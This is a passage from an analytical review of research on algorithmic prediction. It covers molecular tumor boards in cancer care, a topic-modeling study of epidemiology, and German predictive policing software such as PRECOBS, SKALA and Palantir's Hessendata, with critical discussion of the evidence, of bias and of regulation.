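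One partial remedy is to compare a patient's response to a new treatment with her response to the last one. If the last treatment held the cancer back for 100 days and the new one holds it back for 140, the ratio is 1.4, and researchers often count anything above 1.3 as a benefit. In the sarcoma study, 41 of the 125 patients received the treatment the board recommended. The researchers could calculate the ratio for 29 of them, and it exceeded 1.3 in nine. Among patients whose treatment included a PARP inhibitor, it exceeded 1.3 in two of seven. With so few patients, a 95 percent confidence interval for that success rate runs from about 4 to 71 percent. The ratio is probably the closest anyone can come to testing a forecast for one patient, but a tumor's growth may also speed up or slow down for reasons unrelated to the drug.

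*Time dependent outcomes modeling in a real-world analysis* (2026) gives a clearer view of the rankings because it followed a larger group, 949 patients of a Hamburg board. After a year, the cancer had not progressed in 28 percent of those on a targeted drug that the board had given first priority, compared with 12 percent on a second-priority drug and 15 percent on an untargeted treatment. Patients who die while waiting for a drug never count as treated, which can make the drug look better than it is, so the researchers adjusted for this. The top rank seems to be informative, but second-priority drugs did no better than untargeted treatment. However, doctors had chosen which treatment each patient got, so the groups may have differed from the start.

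Russo, Giacobini and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Tumor Boards clinical impact on patient care and structural features*, pooled the evidence from many such boards. Byrne and Kolesar (2026), in *Precision oncology's translation gap*, report that the review covered 78 studies and more than 4,500 patients, and that treatment recommended by a board reduced the risk of progression by 27 to 37 percent, depending on the type of study. Patients also lived longer in the retrospective studies, but in randomized trials the gain in survival was not statistically significant. So the forecasts probably help to delay the disease's progression, but the evidence that they prolong life is weaker.

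### What happens in a tumor board

In *The Role of Algorithms in Molecular Tumour Boards*, Hofmann and Esposito (2025) studied how such forecasts enter the clinic. Over eleven months from February 2022, they attended 17 board meetings at two large cancer centers, one in Germany and one in Italy, and eight teaching webinars in which professionals discussed cases. They also interviewed ten people who worked in or around boards, three of them twice, and read 48 papers about boards around the world.

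They found surprisingly little discussion. Ten to fifteen specialists met, often weekly, to go through cases that pathologists had prepared, with two or three slides for each patient. Silence meant approval, and in about two thirds of the cases the board accepted the prepared recommendation with little discussion. An information sheet on German university hospitals describes a session that covered 33 patients in 112 minutes, less than three and a half minutes each. Afterwards the recommendation went to the treating doctor. In the published studies, doctors and patients followed between 17 and 68 percent of recommendations.

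Nobody in the meetings talked about algorithms, although every case depended on them. Besides the programs that process the sequence, pathologists used databases such as VarSome and CIViC, which link mutations to diseases and drugs. The makers of these databases fill them partly by using software to search thousands of papers. Yet a board administrator told Hofmann and Esposito that algorithms played no role in the board. An oncologist cared only about "the quality of the biomarker, not where it comes from". The bioinformaticians, who thought the boards were the right place to watch algorithms enter the clinic, participated least in the discussion.

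Hofmann and Esposito argue that doctors' training covers molecular biology but not algorithms. The board presents the software's output as biomarkers, which doctors already know how to use. They think this translation works better the less people notice it, and that it explains why boards have spread even though so little happens in them. The boards also check the software's suggestions. One bioinformatician said that algorithms are bad at stopping at the right point and at giving reasons against a treatment, so somebody has to decide which suggestions to ignore.

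A later test fits that last remark. In *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues (2025) gave the chatbot 20 real cases from a molecular tumor board. It proposed a median of three treatments per case where the experts proposed one, according to *Putting the I in AML*, and some of its suggestions had poor support. Newer, stronger models may be better at leaving things out.

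The larger claim, that silence helps algorithms gain acceptance, is harder to establish from what Hofmann and Esposito observed. Doctors also discuss scans without mentioning the software that produced the image, because they trust it. Hofmann's conference paper suggests another motive for the silence. A treatment decision that rested openly on a black box would be hard to defend ethically or legally, so it is convenient to present the algorithm as merely calculating what the genes cause. Byrne and Kolesar report that Germany, Italy and France now require a board's review before insurers pay for targeted and off-label drugs, so hospitals may also have a financial reason to hold these meetings, even if the meetings add little.

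One way to choose between these explanations would be to tell some boards where a suggestion came from, hide the source from others, and compare how often they follow it. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026) tested only a board that knew the source. The board decided on 17 patients as usual and then saw the recommendations of two small language models. In one case, a model substantially improved the decision by pointing out a missing examination. Doctors in at least one clinic were thus willing to consider advice they knew came from an algorithm, though this was an ordinary tumor board and the study had no comparison group.

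### Research and care

Hofmann and Esposito conclude that research and care are growing further apart in precision medicine, although many sociologists think the boundary between them is blurring. They also saw plenty of evidence for blurring. Patients often have to join a trial to get an experimental drug, and clinicians and researchers sit on the same boards and use the same databases. But a clinician looks at a trial result to see how the patient is doing, whereas a researcher needs findings that apply to other patients. Hofmann and Esposito argue that the more the two sides depend on each other, the more this difference matters and the more translation it takes to connect them.

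If Clara joins a trial and suffers side effects, her doctor may want to lower the dose, while the researchers need her to stay on the protocol dose so that her result is comparable with the others. Hofmann and Esposito argue convincingly that sharing a trial does not merge these two aims. But their opponents mostly describe shared places, people and data, and these can overlap more and more while the aims remain distinct. Distinct aims also don't imply that the separation is becoming sharper. Doctors and researchers had different aims before tumor sequencing existed, and eleven months of observation cannot show a trend over decades.

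### Two kinds of epidemiology

The project looked for a longer trend in epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed and what causes it. Population epidemiologists study whole communities and causes such as poverty, housing or polluted water. Clinical epidemiologists apply similar methods to the diagnosis and treatment of patients. The epidemiologist John Last considered the term "clinical epidemiology" an oxymoron because he thought epidemiology was properly the study of communities. Even so, both groups used largely the same statistics in the late twentieth century. In *Precision Epidemiology*, Esposito, Angelini and Schneider (2024) asked whether machine learning was dividing the two groups again.

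They collected 67,838 abstracts published from 2000 to 2019 in leading journals listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Of these, 10,731 came from a search for machine learning methods and 57,107 from a search for classical statistical methods. They analyzed the abstracts with structural topic modeling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, treats each group as a topic, and estimates how much of each text belongs to each topic. The method can also relate topics to facts about the texts, and here they used the year of publication to see which topics grew or shrank.

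Esposito and colleagues sorted the first 40 of the model's 150 topics by hand, assigning 17 to clinical epidemiology, 15 to population epidemiology and eight to neither. The share of the population topics hardly changed in twenty years, whether they concerned methods or other subjects. The clinical topics grew until 2008, declined slightly until 2016 and then grew again, with those on methods rising much more steeply than the other clinical topics. Esposito and colleagues conclude that clinical epidemiology has followed the rise of algorithmic methods and moved closer to bioinformatics, while population epidemiology has followed the steadier development of statistics.

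The timing supports this only for the last few years. Until 2015, clinical methods and other clinical subjects rose and fell together, so new methods do not explain the first wave of growth. Two curves can also rise together for unrelated reasons. The methods also seem less separate than the conclusion implies. The machine learning search originally found 10,822 articles, and 5,706 of them, more than half, also appeared in the statistical methods search. Judging by the final counts, Esposito and colleagues kept most of this overlap in the machine learning group. They found that the two groups appeared in largely different journals, but they had drawn their sample partly from journals of computational biology and medical informatics, where one would expect to find machine learning.

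Word patterns in abstracts show what researchers write about and which terms they use together, but not what doctors do. A hospital can buy forecasting software without publishing anything about it, and researchers can write about a method for years before it affects any prescriptions. The data are also old, because Esposito and colleagues deliberately stopped at 2019 to keep articles on COVID-19 from overwhelming the other topics. But they note that researchers took up new predictive techniques during the pandemic, and that some now want to use machine learning for public health, for example to decide how often different groups of women need breast screening. Population epidemiologists may therefore have caught up since 2019.

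## Policing: from crime forecast to police action

Predictive policing is the use of software to forecast crime so that police can try to prevent it. Some systems forecast where crime is likely, such as neighborhoods at risk of burglary in the coming week. Others score people for their risk of committing a crime or becoming the victim of one. German police have mostly used forecasts of places. In the lecture *Predictive Policing*, Bode (2020) explained that SKALA, North Rhine-Westphalia's burglary software, cannot predict when or why a particular offender will strike and was not intended to.

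The project starts from the point that "prediction by itself is not prevention" (CORDIS). For a forecast to prevent a burglary, an analyst has to pass it on, a station has to spare a patrol, and the officers have to do something that stops the burglar. Even an accurate forecast can fail at any of these steps. Police also have no remedy for a high-scoring neighborhood that is as specific as the drug a doctor can give after an actionable finding.

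### How the software forecasts burglaries

*Vorhersagen und Entscheiden* (Egbert, Esposito and Heimstädt 2021) compares two programs used in Germany. PRECOBS, developed by an institute in Oberhausen, relies on the theory that a professional burglar who succeeds in one place will soon return to the same area. The software checks each reported burglary for signs of a professional, such as a drilled window. A smashed window counts as evidence against a professional, because professionals avoid noise. If the signs point to a professional, the software issues an alarm for the surrounding area.

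SKALA, which the state's criminal police office developed between 2015 and 2018, combines seven theories of crime with about 15 million case records and commercial data on buildings, transport and purchasing power. Childless couples with two incomes matter, for example, because their homes are often empty during the day. Each week the software scores every residential quarter for burglary risk. Egbert and colleagues consider PRECOBS understandable, because officers already knew that burglars come back, but SKALA opaque, because no officer can easily follow how so many factors produce one score.

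### Fitting forecasts to patrols

*Actionable predictions* (Heimstädt and Egbert 2025) follows the designers of such a system in a German police research unit over twelve months. The designers adjusted the number of forecasts, and the times and areas they covered, to what they thought patrol officers could use. Heimstädt and Egbert call this work calibration and argue that it is how people make a forecast actionable. The project's publications do not name the state, but CORDIS reports that the interior ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia permitted the research and that the project worked with the SKALA team, so the software is very probably a later version of SKALA.

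An early report on the same fieldwork, by Egbert and Heimstädt in *Predictive Policing*, describes how the police experimented with the size of the forecast areas. If an area was too large, officers could not make sense of the forecast, and if it was too small, the forecast might become too unreliable. A quarter now has about 400 households. If burglars hit one household in 200 each year, a quarter of that size has two burglaries a year, while a street with 20 households has one every ten years, which gives the software far less data to learn from.

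The designers also limit how many forecasts officers receive. Every Monday, a member of the unit copies the latest burglary data onto a USB stick and takes it to computers outside the police network. The software there calculates a score between 0 and 100 for each quarter. One spreadsheet ranks all the quarters in a police district. A second lists only the most threatened quarters, perhaps five out of forty, but in some weeks a district doesn't get this list because no forecast is good enough.

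A quarter that scores 70 has much less than a 70 percent chance of a burglary, and the unit's weekly email warns recipients that the score is not a probability. When Egbert and Heimstädt asked what the score meant, several members of the unit said they did not know exactly and referred them to the data scientist who had developed it, who was unavailable that day. This opacity is milder than the kind the project's theory describes, since she could apparently explain the score.

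Egbert and Heimstädt also prefer the term "granularization" to "individualization" for these forecasts, because the software divides the state into smaller areas without singling out a household or a person. The size of those areas depends partly on what suits a patrol, which the designers had to guess. They had decided from the start not to track what local stations did with the forecasts, so that officers would not feel monitored.

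### Precision policing

Jan Terpstra, Nicholas Fyfe and Renze Salet studied police reforms in the Netherlands and Scotland and argued that police were becoming "abstract". Officers relied more on computer systems and less on personal knowledge, and grew more distant from the people they served. In *Algorithmic crime prevention*, Egbert and Esposito (2024) reply that this argument confuses knowing residents personally with paying attention to local conditions. They argue that software can help officers pay attention to local conditions without replacing personal contact. They call this "precision policing", a term from American police reform for focusing on the places and people most closely linked to crime while building community trust.

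Their evidence comes from the same research unit and three local police districts, and includes 47 interviews and about 75 hours of observation. In one district, police responded to forecasts with both extra patrols and advice to residents. Some officers walked through the quarter, asking people to lock their doors and telling them what to report. Others parked a van in the marketplace to display burglar-proof windows and locks. In another project, the unit asked every bank in the state about the security of its cash machines, which gangs were blowing up. It rated each machine red, yellow or green, partly by its distance from the Netherlands, where police believed most of the gangs lived. Police advisers were then to visit the riskiest sites.

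These cases show that computers need not distance police from the public, but not that they usually bring the two closer, because Egbert and Esposito chose an unusually experimental unit and local stations often did nothing with its forecasts. They also did not measure whether residents had more contact with officers or suffered fewer burglaries. The district also set up checkpoints to look for vans with Eastern European license plates, a targeted measure that may not build much trust among the drivers.

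The unit also tried to narrow its forecasts from city quarters to short stretches of street. In one city, 3.86 percent of 14,869 street segments accounted for half of all home burglaries from 2012 to 2016. However, rare events always look concentrated when there are many places to count them in. If a city with that many segments had only 1,000 burglaries, half of them would fit into 500 segments, or 3.4 percent, even if no segment had more than one. To judge how concentrated the burglaries were, one would need to know their total and compare their distribution with what chance would produce.

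### Office staff and patrol officers

Egbert and colleagues use Luhmann's theory of organizations to ask what forecasting software changes within the police. Such software can affect all three things that, according to Luhmann, limit the decisions people make in an organization: its programs (rules for what counts as a correct decision), its communication channels, and its staff.

Some police programs set a goal, such as fewer burglaries in a district, and let officers choose the means. To justify a measure, officers need some idea of why it should work. Opaque software makes this harder, because it is difficult to choose between a patrol, better locks and brighter streetlights if nobody can tell why an area scored high.

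Communication changes because office staff now send forecasts to patrol officers, who may fear that their knowledge of the street will count for less. An official in charge of introducing PRECOBS said that officers with 30 years in the job would not follow a map without knowing why. Officers may also come to see their expertise as knowing what to do in a forecast area instead of where to look for burglars. Dutch police solved the problem by having intelligence officers interpret the forecasts for their colleagues. The intelligence officers did not fully understand the software either, but patrol officers at least knew what to expect from a colleague.

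Egbert and colleagues say PRECOBS spread quickly in Germany because it was easy to understand. But in December 2022, Egbert and Heimstädt knew of only three German states with forecasting software, and the programs included SKALA but not PRECOBS. Egbert and Esposito think SKALA lasted because the police developed it themselves and hired data scientists to maintain it. Its survival at headquarters is little evidence that patrol officers accepted it, though, since so many stations ignored the forecasts.

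### Prevention or repression?

German law separates preventing crime from prosecuting it. Police have considerable freedom in prevention, but once they treat someone as a suspect, the code of criminal procedure limits what they may do. In a 2022 book chapter, Egbert argues that predictive policing blurs this distinction. A targeted forecast gives police a reason to act before any crime has occurred and without a concrete danger, but their actions may still be coercive. Egbert calls such policing "prepressive".

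In 2013, Chicago police introduced the Strategic Subject List, which forecast which people were at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. Officers visited people with high scores to warn them. When a forecast is about a place, officers may decide for themselves whom to suspect. Egbert and colleagues report that German patrols took PRECOBS alarms as a cue to watch for Eastern Europeans, and Dutch officers took drug forecasts as a cue to check "junkies".

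Whether a forecast blurs the line thus depends mostly on what police do with it. An identity check restricts people in a way that advice about locks does not. The same map of street segments can lead to different kinds of police action. Egbert and Esposito welcome the segments because police can work on the causes of burglary with shopkeepers, social workers and church leaders. In the 2021 article, Egbert and colleagues warned that a forecast for one stretch of street could lead to measures against a single person.

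### When no burglary follows

Suppose the software flags 200 quarters, each with a 5 percent chance of a burglary that week. Without extra patrols, police would expect about ten burglaries. If patrols halve the risk, they can expect about five, and about 195 quarters will have none. The patrols will have prevented a burglary in about five of those, but nobody can tell which, because the other 190 would have had none anyway. Now suppose the real risk is only 2.5 percent and the patrols deter nobody. Police would again expect about five burglaries, so they cannot tell from the records whether the patrols worked or the software overstated the risk.

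Researchers tried to tell them apart in an evaluation of forecasting software in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe. Local police did not receive the alarms for a control group and carried on as usual (Gerstner 2023). But burglaries had fallen sharply since about 2015, and Gerstner found it hard to judge the software with so few cases. The difference between ten burglaries and five in the example above could also easily be luck.

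Unlike the online shop, the unit that Heimstädt and Egbert studied could not learn from performativity, because it received data on each week's burglaries but did not follow up on where patrols had gone. If patrols deter burglars, the neighbourhood looks safer in the data, so its score may fall and the patrols may leave just when they are working.

Critics of predictive policing worry about forecasts that confirm themselves. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offenses a month and one patrol that detects ten of them. If police send a second patrol to one district, they may detect 20 there and still only ten in the other. Software that learns from these records will rate the district with two patrols as twice as dangerous, and police may send it more patrols. *The Digital Leviathan*, a thesis on the Danish police platform POL-INTEL, traces feedback loops of this kind and finds that officers'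 racially biased profiling feeds biased data into the platform.

Egbert and Heimstädt argue that this cannot happen with burglary forecasts, because victims usually report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, and the software does not learn from other offenses that a patrol might discover. The argument is convincing for burglary, but it depends on the type of crime and would not apply to drug forecasts. According to Polizei NRW's *Further strengthening of data analysis to combat residential burglary in NRW*, SKALA also covers commercial burglaries and vehicle crime, which victims mostly report as well.

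CORDIS lists bias as the project's main problem for policing, but the publications only partly address it. The burglary data avoid one kind of bias because they come from victims' reports, but officers can still be biased in deciding whom to stop. Egbert and colleagues mention police attention to Eastern Europeans as an example of blurred prevention, and Egbert and Esposito list the checkpoints without discussing discrimination. Neither article gives figures on who was stopped or compares residents of flagged quarters with residents elsewhere. This is a missed opportunity, because the project had access to patrols and lists of forecasts.

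### From contagion models to data platforms

Chicago's list drew on research into how gun violence spreads through social networks. In *A Pandemic of Prediction*, Heimstädt, Egbert and Esposito (2021) treat this as a case of a contagion model moving from public health to policing. In both fields, a person at risk can also be a risk to others. They argue that tools moved the other way during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Palantir, an American data company that supplies police forces, worked with Britain's National Health Service. They add that expectations of a later move back to policing shaped Germany's contact-tracing app, the Corona-Warn-App. These links are looser than the "circular movement" they describe, because a contagion model changed fields only in Chicago. The British case involves a company's software, and the German case involves what people thought might happen.

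German police have meanwhile become more interested in data platforms. Palantir's Gotham connects separate police databases so that officers can search them together. It helps officers find patterns themselves, whereas SKALA issues a finished forecast. Egbert and colleagues see a new form of opacity in this, because officers cannot tell how the software steers their search or what they would have found by searching differently. Platforms also return police attention to individuals, since detectives use them to investigate people.

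Hesse was the first German state to use Gotham, in 2017, under the name Hessendata. *In Palantir we trust?* (Ulbricht and Egbert 2024) identifies many obstacles to regulating it, partly because the state has to supervise itself as well as the company. The paper concludes that effective control also requires public transparency and the separation of powers. In 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court set narrow limits on automated police data analysis. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle 2026) reports that the federal and state governments have since responded with various rules, two of which already face constitutional complaints. Such analysis tools usually count as high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act, according to *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer 2026).

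In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, Botta (2026) considers the laws that let police permanently pool data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders unconstitutional, because they set no time limits or thresholds for storage. The objection concerns the pooling itself, which happens before any analysis, so it would apply even if the platform never produced a forecast.

Seven German states had at least tested predictive policing by December 2022, but only KrimPro in Berlin, Hessendata and SKALA were still in use then. Egbert and Esposito described the software of the police unit they studied as still running in 2024, but it is unclear whether either of the older forecasting programs, SKALA or KrimPro, is in use in 2026.

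*Palantir und digitale Souveränität* (Esposito and Egbert, 2026) explains why platforms appeal to police forces. Police computer systems have grown complicated over many years, and a company like Palantir offers a ready solution, but the forces may come to depend on that company and its technology. Hesse may soon find out how dependent it is, because its license for the software is due to expire in 2027, according to n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026).
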